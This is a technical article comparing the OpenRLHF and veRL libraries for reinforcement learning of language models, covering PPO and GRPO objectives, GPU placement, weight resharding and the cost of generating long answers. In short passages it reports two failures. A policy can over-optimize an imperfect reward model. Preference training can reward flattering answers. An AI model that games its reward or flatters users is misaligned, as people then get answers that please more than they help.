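# Shared software for reinforcement learning of reasoning and of alignment in language models

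## The training loop and its two uses

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by scoring its actions. Each action receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Developers of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents, apply these methods late in training, after a model has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. The later stages, called post-training, turn the text predictor into a program that answers questions, writes working code and declines dangerous requests.

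Reinforcement learning was first used in post-training to fit models to human preferences. OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both released in 2022, made this use famous as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers now also use reinforcement learning to make models better at mathematics, programming and using software tools, and they spend more on computing as a result. Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reinforcement learning stage of the open model Olmo 3.1 Think 32B took four weeks on 200 GPUs, the processors used for most AI training. At that scale, faster software lets developers run more experiments for the same money.

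### The loop, step by step

Both uses repeat the same six steps until the developer stops the run.

1. **Draw prompts.** The software takes a batch of prompts from a dataset: maths problems, say, or requests from users.
2. **Generate rollouts.** The policy, which is the language model in training, writes one or more answers to each prompt, token by token. One such answer is a rollout; if the model calls tools along the way, the rollout is the whole sequence of actions. The processes that do this work are rollout workers.
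3. **Score the rollouts.** Each rollout gets a reward. The scorer may be a verifier (a program that checks the answer), a reward model (a model trained on preference data) or an AI judge (a language model prompted to grade).
4. **Compute advantages.** The software converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the rollout did than expected.
5. **Update the policy.** A process called the learner changes the policy's parameters, or weights, so that tokens with positive advantages become more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely.
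6. **Copy the weights back.** The rollout workers load the new parameters, a step known as weight synchronization, and the next round begins.

*HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the software package veRL, groups this work into three stages: generation, preparation and learning. The RLHF systems it describes typically hold four large models: the policy, the reward model, a critic that estimates how much reward to expect, and a reference model, which is usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. Only the policy and the critic change during the loop. The other two take the finished answers as input and output numbers.

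*DeepSeekMath* (2024) used a training set of about 144,000 maths questions. For each question, the policy wrote 64 answers of up to 1,024 tokens, so one question could require about 65,000 generated tokens. The learner made a single update after each round of generation.

### What each update maximizes

Over the whole run, the developer wants high rewards from a policy that has not drifted too far from its starting point. In a notation close to Lambert's, the objective is

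$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $x$ for a prompt from the dataset $D$, $y$ for an answer that the policy $\pi_\theta$ generates, and $r(x,y)$ for its reward. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the policy and the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ assign the same probabilities to every answer, and it grows as those probabilities move further apart. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

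The KL penalty exists because rewards are imperfect. A reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy optimized too hard against it produces answers that score well but serve users badly, a failure known as over-optimization. Verifiers do not remove the problem. In *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented post-training project, lowering $\beta$ during training on checkable problems let the policy drift farther, and the average score over a broad set of benchmarks usually fell. Reasoning researchers still often drop the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), both about mathematics with tools, omit it, the former to encourage exploration. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) keeps the term in its objective. The presence of a KL penalty therefore does not reliably indicate whether a model is being trained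 for reasoning or for alignment.

The objective leaves open how far to move the parameters in one update. The standard method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested on simulated robots and Atari games. For a language model, each token counts as an action, and the learner maximizes

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

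In code, the PPO loss is the negative of this quantity, and the learner minimizes it. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything the policy generated before it, and $A_t$ is the token's advantage. The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the token's probability under the current policy with its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the version that generated the rollout. The clip function holds this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, commonly 0.8 and 1.2. With these values, once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. Taking the minimum makes the estimate pessimistic, because changes beyond the clip range are ignored when they would improve the objective but count in full when they make it worse.

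Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at $\epsilon=0.2$ averaged 0.82, and the same method with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39. The policies were tiny networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so the scores are weak evidence about language models.

PPO's advantages come from the critic, and the critic is expensive. As *DeepSeekMath* points out, it is typically another model of about the policy's size, and it is hard to train because the reward usually arrives only at the last token. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, removes the critic. The policy answers the same prompt $G$ times, and the group supplies its own baseline:

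$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of answer $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. The learner puts these values into the clipped formula, averages over the tokens of each answer and then over the group. The KL penalty also moves: RLHF with PPO usually subtracts it from the reward token by token, and GRPO subtracts it from the objective directly.

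Suppose the policy answers one maths problem four times and a verifier returns the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5 and each reward differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. (Code that divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation gets 0.58, and advantages of about ±0.87.) The update makes every token in the first and fourth answers more likely, including those in any clumsy steps, and every token in the other two less likely.

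Suppose the learner takes several steps on this batch, with $\epsilon=0.2$. A token in the first answer that has risen from probability 0.50 to 0.60 has a ratio of 1.2, the upper limit, so the clip stops the upward push. A token in the second answer that has fallen from 0.50 to 0.40 has reached the lower limit of 0.8. But if a token in that wrong answer has risen from 0.50 to 0.65, its ratio is 1.3. The minimum is then −1.3 rather than the clipped −1.2, and the downward push continues. On the first step after generation, every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. The clip matters when the learner reuses a batch, or when the rollouts come from older weights, as they do in systems that generate and learn at the same time.

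The advantages depend on the mix of rewards as well as their size. If only one answer in four were correct, its advantage would be +1.73 and each wrong answer's would be −0.58, so a rare success gets more weight. If all four are correct, the numerators and the standard deviation are all zero. Implementations such as the one in *AgentMath* add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the advantages zero too. The learner then gets no signal from the four rollouts, though they took as much compute to generate as any others.

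### Reasoning training and alignment training

These formulas do not depend on where $r$ comes from, so one loop can serve two purposes. Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that rewards solving tasks such as mathematics, code or tool use, mostly tasks whose answers a program can check. In the plainest version, used in *ReSyn* (2026), each question has its own verifier, which returns 1 for a correct solution and 0 for any other. Alignment training is reinforcement learning that rewards conformity with human preferences (preference training) or safety rules (safety training). Its rewards usually come from models. Safe-RLHF, one of the algorithms that veRL's developers set out to support, adds a separate cost model so that training can fit safety labels as well as preferences.

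Whether training counts as reasoning or alignment depends on what the reward measures, not on the type of scorer. *DeepSeekMath* scored its maths answers with a reward model, but that model had learned from judgments of correctness, so this was reasoning training. *Tulu 3* included instructions whose fulfilment a program can verify, such as a limit on length. This case is borderline because the reward is as checkable as one for mathematics but measures whether the model did what the user asked. A count of "verifiable" training runs would group it with mathematics.

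Alignment training can also be shallower than its name suggests. Lambert gives the example of a user who panics about a presentation the next day. One answer bluntly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while the other gives similar advice more warmly. Preference training that favours the second answer counts as alignment training because the reward measures what people prefer. It makes the model more pleasant to talk to, but not necessarily safer or more honest. If the people who compare answers like flattery, flattering answers will earn higher rewards. Speeding up this kind of training improves alignment training in the technical sense, but it may not improve anything that a safety researcher cares about.

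Safety training can be computationally just like reasoning training. For example, a model might have to write out how a safety rule applies to a request before answering or refusing, and be rewarded for following the rule correctly. The reward makes this alignment training, but the rollouts may be as long as a worked proof, and generating them will put a heavy load on the same parts of the software. Training speed may therefore depend more on the length of the answers than on their purpose.

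Training for reasoning can also affect alignment. In *Tulu 3*'s 8-billion-parameter model, the stage that rewarded only verifiable answers raised the score on grade-school maths problems from 84.3 to 87.6, while the average over six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5. These are small changes in one model.

The software was also built for alignment first and later used for reasoning as well. ColossalChat and DeepSpeed-Chat, which appeared around the same time, were tools for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) lists ColossalChat among the first complete open-source RLHF pipelines. Sheng and colleagues presented veRL in 2024 as a system for aligning models with human values. *Tulu 3* then introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Its developers kept PPO but needed no reward model in the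 loop, and they adopted the practice of reserving some GPUs for generation from OpenRLHF, another RLHF package. In *OpenRLHF*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) described that package as a framework for both human feedback and verifiable rewards. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) used veRL's GRPO code unmodified, with a correct-or-incorrect check as the reward, and *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls veRL simply a framework for "RL post-training". Both packages are popular. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) counted 23,926 GitHub stars for veRL and 10,097 for OpenRLHF on 19 October 2026.

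### Alignment without live rollouts

Developers also align models with methods that use little or none of this loop. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a fixed set of good answers through next-token prediction, as in pretraining, so no answers have to be generated or scored during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a reward model. The pairs may come from the model itself, but the basic method collects them once, before training. Iterative versions generate new answers between rounds. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning requires a far larger investment in infrastructure than either method.

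Skipping rollouts saves computation but can produce a weaker model. *DeepSeekMath* compared training on answers from the original model with training on answers from the current one. The two did about equally well early on, but training on the current model's answers did clearly better later, once the policy had moved away from its starting point. The experiment used mathematics problems and a method that simply imitates correct answers, so it is indirect evidence about training on preferences. It suggests why developers who could align a model entirely offline might still use rollouts.

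Reasoning training and alignment training share a loop and much of its code, but they can differ in how long the model's answers are, what scores them, and how much of the work is done in the loop. AI agents have begun to write and tune this kind of software, which raises the question of whether their improvements help one kind of training more than the other.

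## How OpenRLHF and veRL distribute the loop across machines

OpenRLHF and veRL (spelled verl in its own documentation) both spread the training loop over many GPUs, but they started from different designs. Sheng and colleagues note that older reinforcement learning frameworks handled neural networks of at most a few hundred megabytes. A language model's weights alone can exceed the memory of a single GPU.

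### Why the loop is hard to distribute

The four models of a PPO run need different amounts of memory. The GPUs hold only the parameters of the reference and reward models, which stay fixed. They must also hold gradients and the optimizer's running averages for the policy and the critic, which are trained. Sheng and colleagues stored parameters as 16-bit numbers and the gradients and averages as 32-bit numbers. A policy with 7 billion parameters then takes 14 GB for the parameters, 28 GB for the gradients and 56 GB for the two averages that the Adam optimizer keeps. The total of 98 GB exceeds the 80 GB on each of their A100 GPUs, whereas a reference model of the same size needs 14 GB. The models can also differ in size. Some developers pair a 7-billion-parameter policy with a critic and a reward model of 70 billion parameters each.

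Engineers therefore combine several ways of spreading the models across GPUs. Data parallelism gives each group of GPUs a copy of the model and a share of the batch. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across GPUs, and pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs.

The way of splitting a model across GPUs that works best for training works poorly for generation. Training processes whole answers at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and splitting the model into many pieces spreads both the arithmetic and the memory use across the GPUs. Generation produces one token at a time. For each token, the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory but does comparatively little arithmetic with them, so a finely split model leaves much of the hardware's computing power idle. On eight GPUs, a 7-billion-parameter model might train in eight pieces but generate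 faster as four copies, each split across two GPUs.

Sheng and colleagues measured the difference on 16 GPUs. Splitting a 7-billion-parameter model into two pieces for generation, instead of the eight used for training, cut generation time by 60.3%. For a 13-billion-parameter model, four pieces were best and cut the time by 36.4%. Using still fewer pieces brought no further gain, because each GPU then had to hold more of the key-value cache. This cache stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole answer at every token.

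The weights change with every update, so the software must keep moving them from the learning layout to the generation layout. For a policy with 70 billion parameters, it moves 140 GB per round. Sheng and colleagues, citing earlier work on OpenRLHF, report that this takes up to 36.4% of a round's time when the two stages run on different GPUs. The first OpenRLHF paper, which Hu and colleagues published in 2024, reports a much lower share for a model of that size, about 2.5% (112 of 4,489 seconds). The share depends on the network and on how long the rest of the round takes, so the higher figure is better read as a bad case than as a typical one.

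### OpenRLHF: existing tools on separate GPUs

Hu and colleagues built OpenRLHF from existing tools. Ray, a general-purpose scheduler for work on many machines, starts the models and assigns them GPUs. vLLM, an inference engine, generates the answers. DeepSpeed trains the policy and the critic with ZeRO, a technique that splits parameters, gradients and optimizer data across GPUs so that no GPU has to store a full set. After an update, OpenRLHF sends the new weights from DeepSpeed to vLLM through NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs.

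In 2024, OpenRLHF was distinctive in giving the four models separate GPUs. DeepSpeed-Chat kept all four on the same GPUs, which left little memory for answers in progress and kept batches small. This mattered because generation took 80% of the time in Hu and colleagues' profile of a 7-billion-parameter run. In their 70-billion-parameter test on 32 GPUs, vLLM ran on 16, and the training copy of the policy, the critic, the reference model and the reward model had four each.

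OpenRLHF processed 1,024 prompts 1.82 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast with models of 13 to 70 billion. At 7 billion parameters, generation time fell from 590 to 263 seconds, but learning time rose from 126 to 171, plausibly because fewer GPUs were doing it. At 70 billion, learning time also fell, from 3,763 to 1,801 seconds. Hu and colleagues attribute the speedup to vLLM's faster generation and to Ray's placement, which splits and offloads the weights less. They tuned DeepSpeed-Chat and fixed bugs in it, which makes it a more credible baseline than a rival system with default settings.

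In the later version 0.11.2, OpenRLHF runs every job through a common interface to these parts, called an agent executor. In the default, single-turn mode, the policy answers each prompt once, and a reward model or the user's own function scores the answer. For multi-turn tasks, the user writes two functions, `reset` and `step`, and the policy alternates between generating text and reading feedback, such as the result of a unit test.

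Either way, the learner receives the exact tokens that vLLM generated. The same text can break into tokens in more than one way, so if the software converted an answer to text and back, the learner might adjust the probabilities of tokens that the policy never chose. The interface keeps the learning algorithm separate from the mode, so users can run PPO or GRPO in either mode.

### veRL: one controller for the plan, many for the work

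In a single-controller design, one process manages the whole distributed program and sends instructions to every GPU. This is convenient for programmers, but running a large language model can involve billions of small operations, and dispatching them all from one process is too slow.

In a multi-controller design, every GPU runs a program and gets its instructions from the local CPU. Sending instructions this way adds almost no overhead, but no process tracks the whole system. Each send command in the policy's code must line up with a matching receive command in the critic's code, so a developer who changes one model often has to edit the others too. According to Sheng and colleagues, OpenRLHF, DeepSpeed-Chat and Nvidia's NeMo-Aligner all worked this way in 2024.

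veRL combines the designs. A single controller handles the dataflow, meaning the order in which the models run and the data that each one needs from the others. One round of training has only a few such steps, so the controller sends few messages. Within each step, many controllers run the model across its own GPUs. The user's program then reads much like the algorithm: generate answers, estimate values, compute rewards, update the policy. In Sheng and colleagues' examples, PPO takes eight lines, and Safe-RLHF, with its additional cost model, takes five more.

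Each of those lines uses a transfer protocol that gathers the output from one model's GPUs and distributes it to the next model's GPUs, however each model is divided. In the original design, the controller passed along only references, and the data moved between GPUs, to avoid a central bottleneck. In early 2026, however, verl's developers wrote that their controller was handling data as well as instructions, and that this slowed transfers between components, especially with images and video. Version 0.7 added an experimental component, TransferQueue, which moves the data so that the controller handles only instructions.

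### Resharding between learning and generation

veRL's answer to the two layouts is the 3D-HybridEngine. The policy generates and learns on the same GPUs, and the engine rearranges its weights between the stages, an operation called resharding.

Sheng and colleagues illustrate it with eight GPUs that hold two copies of the policy, each split into quarters. In the first copy, GPU 1 holds the first quarter, GPU 2 the second, and so on. For generation, the policy should be split into halves, so that the same four GPUs can hold two copies. The conventional arrangement pairs neighbours, so GPUs 1 and 2 form one copy and GPUs 3 and 4 the other. GPU 2 then needs the second half of the model, but it holds the second quarter, which belongs to the first half. It must fetch the entire second half and still keep its old quarter for the next round of learning. GPU 3 has the same problem.

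The 3D-HybridEngine instead pairs GPU 1 with GPU 3, and GPU 2 with GPU 4. GPUs 1 and 2 now both need the first half, of which each already holds one quarter, so they simply exchange quarters. GPUs 3 and 4 do the same with the second half. No GPU stores a piece that it cannot use in both stages. Applied to this example, the formulas in the paper give these costs:

| Design | Weights collected per GPU | Peak weights on one GPU | Redundant weights kept |
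|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | 7/8 of the model | whole model | 1/8 |
| veRL with conventional pairing | 3/4 | whole model | 1/4 |
| veRL with the 3D-HybridEngine | 1/4 | half the model | none |

More generally, suppose that the policy has $M$ bytes of weights, $t$ tensor pieces and $p$ pipeline pieces during learning, and $t_g$ and $p_g$ pieces during generation. Each GPU then collects

$$\frac{M}{t_g\,p_g}-\frac{M}{t\,p}$$

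bytes, which is the piece it needs minus the piece it already has. The saving matters most for large models. The 140 GB of a 70-billion-parameter policy cannot pass through an 80 GB GPU in one go, so the older systems had to collect it layer by layer. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, the 3D-HybridEngine cut the transition time by 55.2% on average. The largest cut, at 70 billion parameters, was 89.1%, or 78.2 seconds.

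### How the two packages compare in speed

The papers on both packages report speed-ups over rival systems, each measured by the winning package's own developers.

| Faster system | Baseline | Training | Models and GPUs | Speed-up | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF | tuned DeepSpeed-Chat | preference, PPO | Llama 2, 7B–70B; 16–32 A800s | 1.82–2.5× | Hu and colleagues, 2024 |
| veRL | DeepSpeed-Chat 0.14.0 | preference, PPO | Llama, 7B–70B; 8–128 A100s | 3.67× on average | Sheng and colleagues, 2024 |
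| veRL | OpenRLHF 0.2.5 | preference, PPO | same | 3.25× on average | Sheng and colleagues, 2024 |
| veRL | NeMo-Aligner 0.2.0 | preference, PPO | same | 12.52× on average | Sheng and colleagues, 2024 |
| OpenRLHF 0.8.5 | veRL 0.4.0 | reasoning, DAPO | distilled Qwen, 1.5B–14B; 8 H200s | 1.15–1.39× on average, by arithmetic | Hu and colleagues, 2025 |
| OpenRLHF | TRL | grade-school maths, GRPO | not given | 3.1× | Hu and colleagues, 2025 |

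veRL's best-known figure, a speed-up of up to 20.57×, comes from the comparison with NeMo-Aligner, which generated answers without a key-value cache and spent up to 81.2% of its time on generation. The smallest gap in the same paper was 1.53×, against OpenRLHF with a 7-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs. Sheng and colleagues also forced every answer to be exactly 1,024 tokens long, because some of the baselines could not start a new answer as soon as a short one finished. That was fair to the baselines, but it removed a cost that real runs pay, the wait for the longest answer in a batch.

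The average speed-ups reported in the 2025 comparison do not match its printed step times. Hu and colleagues report speed-ups of 1.22×, 1.42× and 1.68× for the three model sizes, which they describe as geometric means over four response limits, but the step times give 1.15×, 1.18× and 1.39×. For the 7-billion-parameter model with the longest answers, the two packages were within 3% of each other. The paper also credits part of the gain to DAPO, a relative of GRPO, although both packages ran DAPO with the same settings. It reports a 3.6× speed-up over DeepSpeed-Chat on preference training, using a baseline time of 855.09 seconds. The 2024 paper gives the same time for its 7-billion-parameter test, so the baseline was probably reused rather than measured again.

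veRL won a test on preference training in 2024, and OpenRLHF won a test on reasoning training in 2025. The tests also differed in software versions, hardware, models and answer lengths, so they can't show whether each design suits one kind of training. To find out, someone would have to run both kinds of training on one version of each package with the same model and GPUs.

Neither result describes the current software. OpenRLHF, now at version 0.11.2, handles models that read images and has a new training backend called Molt, which its developers say is more powerful than DeepSpeed and can scale to hundreds of billions of parameters. verl is at version 0.9.1 and moved to its own project organization in January 2026. Its developers list models of up to 671 billion parameters, support for AMD and Ascend chips as well as NVIDIA's, and a growing number of offshoots for robotics, image generation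 and agents.

The designs have also converged. OpenRLHF's developers rewrote the code around a single controller in April 2025 and added a mode in which all the models share GPUs. In version 0.7, veRL's developers replaced the built-in generation code with independent inference servers. The training program sends requests to these servers one at a time.

### Colocated and disaggregated placement

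Both packages now offer several placements, so the user has to choose one. Generation and learning take turns on the same GPUs in a colocated run and use separate GPUs in a disaggregated run.

Colocation wastes little hardware when the stages run in turn. Suppose 16 GPUs take 80 seconds to generate a batch and 20 seconds to learn from it, and each stage's time is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs working on it. A colocated round then takes 100 seconds, plus the time to switch. If 12 GPUs only generate and 4 only learn, generation takes about 107 seconds and learning takes 80. If the two groups take turns, a round takes 187 seconds because one group is always idle. If they work at the same time, a round takes 107 seconds, which is still longer than the colocated 100 seconds before switching time.

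Disaggregation helps when those assumptions fail. Extra GPUs may bring diminishing returns, and a few very long answers can leave the rest of a colocated cluster idle. Griggs and Moritz (2025), in *Open Source RL Libraries for LLMs*, also recommend separation when the two stages need different types of GPU or have to grow independently. (They wrote for Anyscale, which sells services based on Ray, though this advice does not favour any one library.) However, when the stages overlap, the learner uses rollouts from older weights, which can destabilize training.

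In the most detailed placement experiment, Sheng and colleagues found that the fastest layout depended on the number of GPUs and the size of the models. They compared putting all four models on the same GPUs, splitting them into two groups, and giving each model its own GPUs. Sharing was fastest on 16 to 64 GPUs. On 96 and 128 GPUs, 34-billion-parameter models ran fastest in two groups, one with the policy and reference models and the other with the critic and reward models. For 13-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs, giving each model its own GPUs was fastest, with 64 for the policy, 32 for the critic and 16 each for the reference and reward models. They argue that spreading a fixed batch over more GPUs gives each one too little to do, so it becomes better to run different models side by side.

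But the policy used the same 64 GPUs for generation and learning, so the experiment shows where to put the critic, the reward model and the reference model, but gives little evidence on whether generation and learning should share GPUs. The results also apply less to GRPO, which has no critic, and hardly at all to a GRPO run with a verifier and no KL penalty, where the policy is the only large model to place.

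OpenRLHF's documentation recommends the colocated mode for research and sensitive algorithms, and the asynchronous mode for throughput once a recipe has proved stable. In veRL, the `hybrid_engine` setting controls whether generation and learning share GPUs. According to veRL's *Config Explanation*, every trainer except one asynchronous one requires it to be on. Some newer libraries give priority to separation instead. Griggs and Moritz describe slime, from Tsinghua University and the company Z.ai, as supporting colocation but built mainly for separate generation and training.

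### Turning a preference run into a mathematics run

Sheng and colleagues noted in 2024 that a program that checks mathematics or code could replace the reward model in the dataflow. The current documentation shows how little a user has to change. OpenRLHF's main example is a preference run on eight GPUs that trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with PPO and a reward model. The table shows this example adapted to a mathematics run with GRPO, along with the matching settings from verl's documentation. In the mathematics column, the group of four answers comes from a commented option in OpenRLHF's example, and the response limit comes from the longest setting in the 2025 speed test.

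| What changes | Preference run (OpenRLHF) | Mathematics run (OpenRLHF) | Matching veRL setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | `--data.prompt_dataset` names a general collection | the same option names a maths dataset; `--data.label_key answer` supplies the known answers | `data.train_files` |
| Reward source | `--reward.model_name_or_path` names a reward model | `--reward.remote_url` points to a Python file that checks answers | `reward_model.enable` off; `custom_reward_function.path` if no built-in function fits |
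| Reward-model workers | 8 GPUs, shared with the other models | none | none when `reward_model.enable` is off |
| Critic workers | 8 GPUs, shared | none; `--algo.advantage.estimator group_norm` | `algorithm.adv_estimator`: `gae` becomes `grpo` |
| Group size | `--rollout.n_samples_per_prompt 1` | 4 | `actor_rollout_ref.rollout.n` |
| Response limit | `--generate_max_len 1024` | 8192 | `data.max_response_length` |
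| Reference model | `--algo.kl.init_coef 0.01` | 0, if the user drops the KL penalty | `use_kl_loss` and `use_kl_in_reward` |

The user also has to write the reward function. OpenRLHF passes this function the full text of each answer and the correct solution from the dataset, and the function returns a reward for each. For simple problems, a few lines of code can extract the final number and compare it with the solution. A careful user would probably also pick a different starting model, retune the learning rate and check that the longer answers fit in memory.

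The rest of the command can stay as it is. Both runs start the same program, `openrlhf.cli.train_ppo_ray`. Ray places the remaining models, four vLLM engines with two GPUs each generate the answers, and DeepSpeed computes the gradients. The same NCCL code copies the weights back to vLLM, and the same options put vLLM and DeepSpeed to sleep in turn so they can share memory.

A change of purpose requires changing only the prompts and the reward source. A preference run can also use GRPO with a reward model and four answers per prompt, and it can allow 8,192 tokens per answer if the developer wants the model to reason before it replies. Together, the four answers and the higher token limit raise the maximum the policy may generate for one prompt from 1,024 tokens to 32,768, whether a program or a reward model scores the result.

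## Generating answers: response length and the cost of a training step

Raising the limit from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens per prompt doesn't necessarily make a training step take 32 times as long, because the four answers are generated in parallel and most stop well before the limit. But a few very long answers can delay the whole step, because inference engines generate each answer one token at a time.

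### Why generation is slow

The policy generates one token at a time, and the GPU rereads all the weights for each one, so memory bandwidth limits the speed of generation. *StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second for the H800, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. At that rate, reading the 14 GB of a 7-billion-parameter policy takes 4.2 milliseconds, so the GPU can generate at most about 240 tokens per second for a single answer. A 1,000-token answer takes at least 4 seconds, and a 16,000-token answer at least 67. At its peak rate, the chip could do the arithmetic for one token in about 0.014 milliseconds, so its processing units are idle almost all the time.

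Engines make up for this by generating many answers at once, because one reading of the weights serves the whole batch. With these figures, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading only when the batch reaches about 300 answers. Zhong and colleagues likewise say that generation needs a batch size in the hundreds for high throughput.

Such a batch has to fit in memory, and its key-value cache grows with every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each of which stores keys and values for eight attention heads of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token adds

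$$2\times 32\times 8\times 128\times 2=131{,}072\ \text{bytes}$$

to the cache, where the first 2 stands for keys and values. If the weights leave 60 GB free on a GPU, there is room for about 450 answers of 1,000 tokens but only 28 of 16,000. The GPU also has to read this cache for each new token. This is why Zhong and colleagues found that generation time rises faster than learning time as answers get longer.

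When the same team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on sequences of 8,192 tokens, adding GPUs soon stopped speeding up generation, though it continued to speed up learning. The extra GPUs mostly ran more copies of the policy, which doesn't speed up the generation of a single long answer.

### The wait for the longest answer

In a synchronous run, the learner starts only when the whole batch is complete. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DORA*, express the time of a step in a formula that simplifies to

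$$T_{\text{step}}\approx T_{\text{train}}+T_{\text{prefill}}+\tau\,\max_i L_i$$

Here $T_{\text{train}}$ is the learner's time, $T_{\text{prefill}}$ is the time to process the prompts, $\tau$ is the time per generated token, and $L_i$ is the length of answer $i$. The last term contains the maximum length, not the average.

Answers in the same batch can take very different amounts of time to generate. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports that in a batch from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, half of the answers were complete after 13 seconds, 90% after 22 and 99% after 30, but the last one took until about 88. Two thirds of the generation time was therefore spent waiting for the final 1% of answers. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that during mathematics training of a 32-billion-parameter model, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation stage.

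Conversations seem to have a milder tail. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHFSpec*, looked at a million real conversations with 25 language models, where the median response had 378 tokens and the 95th percentile was 1,373. In the mathematics and coding data in *DORA*, the 99th percentile was more than ten times the median. (The percentiles differ, and the conversations were not training rollouts, so this is a loose comparison.)

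Training with an alignment reward still produces a long tail of answer lengths. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared training on mathematics, on code and on tasks scored by an AI judge, whose scores they describe as a reward for human alignment. In all three, the 75th percentile of answer length was between 755 and about 1,100 tokens, while the longest answers reached the limit of 16,000.

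A lower token limit cuts the longest answers short, but it can waste the compute spent on them, which is more than other answers take. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open post-training recipe from Amazon for a model with 106 billion parameters. During reasoning training, the team limited answers to 30,000 tokens and excluded truncated ones from the update. The truncated share rose from about 3% to 15–20% as answers grew longer. In the coding stage, 11–28% of answers hit a limit of 64,000 tokens, so the team doubled the limit. Truncation then almost disappeared, and the reward started rising again.

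### Where the time goes

The oldest breakdowns of step time come from preference training. *An Adaptive Placement and Parallelism Framework for Accelerating RLHF Training* (2023) reports a test of Llama 7B with trlX, an early RLHF library, in which generation took 98% of a step of about 72 seconds. A better arrangement of the models on the same 16 GPUs cut the step to about 10 seconds and generation's share to 35%.

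Newer breakdowns cover long reasoning and agents. *TAILROLL* (2026) reports step times for mathematics training. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for agents in a grid game and in simulated household tasks, and *PEARL* (2026) covers an agent that repairs software. The table gives the response limit where known. For agents, generation time includes time spent on tools and other parts of the environment.

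| Training | Model, response limit and hardware | Generation | Rest of the step | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, PPO, trlX | Llama 7B; 16 GPUs | 98% | 2% | *An Adaptive Placement and Parallelism Framework for Accelerating RLHF Training* |
| The same, better placement | Llama 7B; 16 GPUs | 35% | 65% | the same |
| Preference, PPO | Llama 2 7B; A100s | 80% | 20% | Hu and colleagues, 2024 |
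| AI judge, GRPO | Qwen2.5-14B, 7B judge; 16K; 32 H800s | 71% | scoring 7%, update 22% | Gao and colleagues, 2025 |
| Mathematics, GRPO | Qwen2.5-14B; 16K; 32 H800s | 72% | scoring 5%, update 23% | the same |
| Code, GRPO | Qwen2.5-14B; 16K; 32 H800s | 66% | scoring 13%, update 21% | the same |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-14B; 16K | 62%, by arithmetic | 38% | *TAILROLL* |
| Mathematics, GRPO | 32B; 16K | 91% | 9% | He and colleagues |
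| Code, GRPO | 32B; 16K | 84% | 16% | the same |
| Agents, game and household tasks | Qwen3-8B and 32B; 32K; 16 H800s | over 70% | under 30% | Gao and colleagues, 2026 |
| Agent, software repair | Qwen3-8B; four times as many GPUs for generation as for learning | 82% | 18% | *PEARL* |

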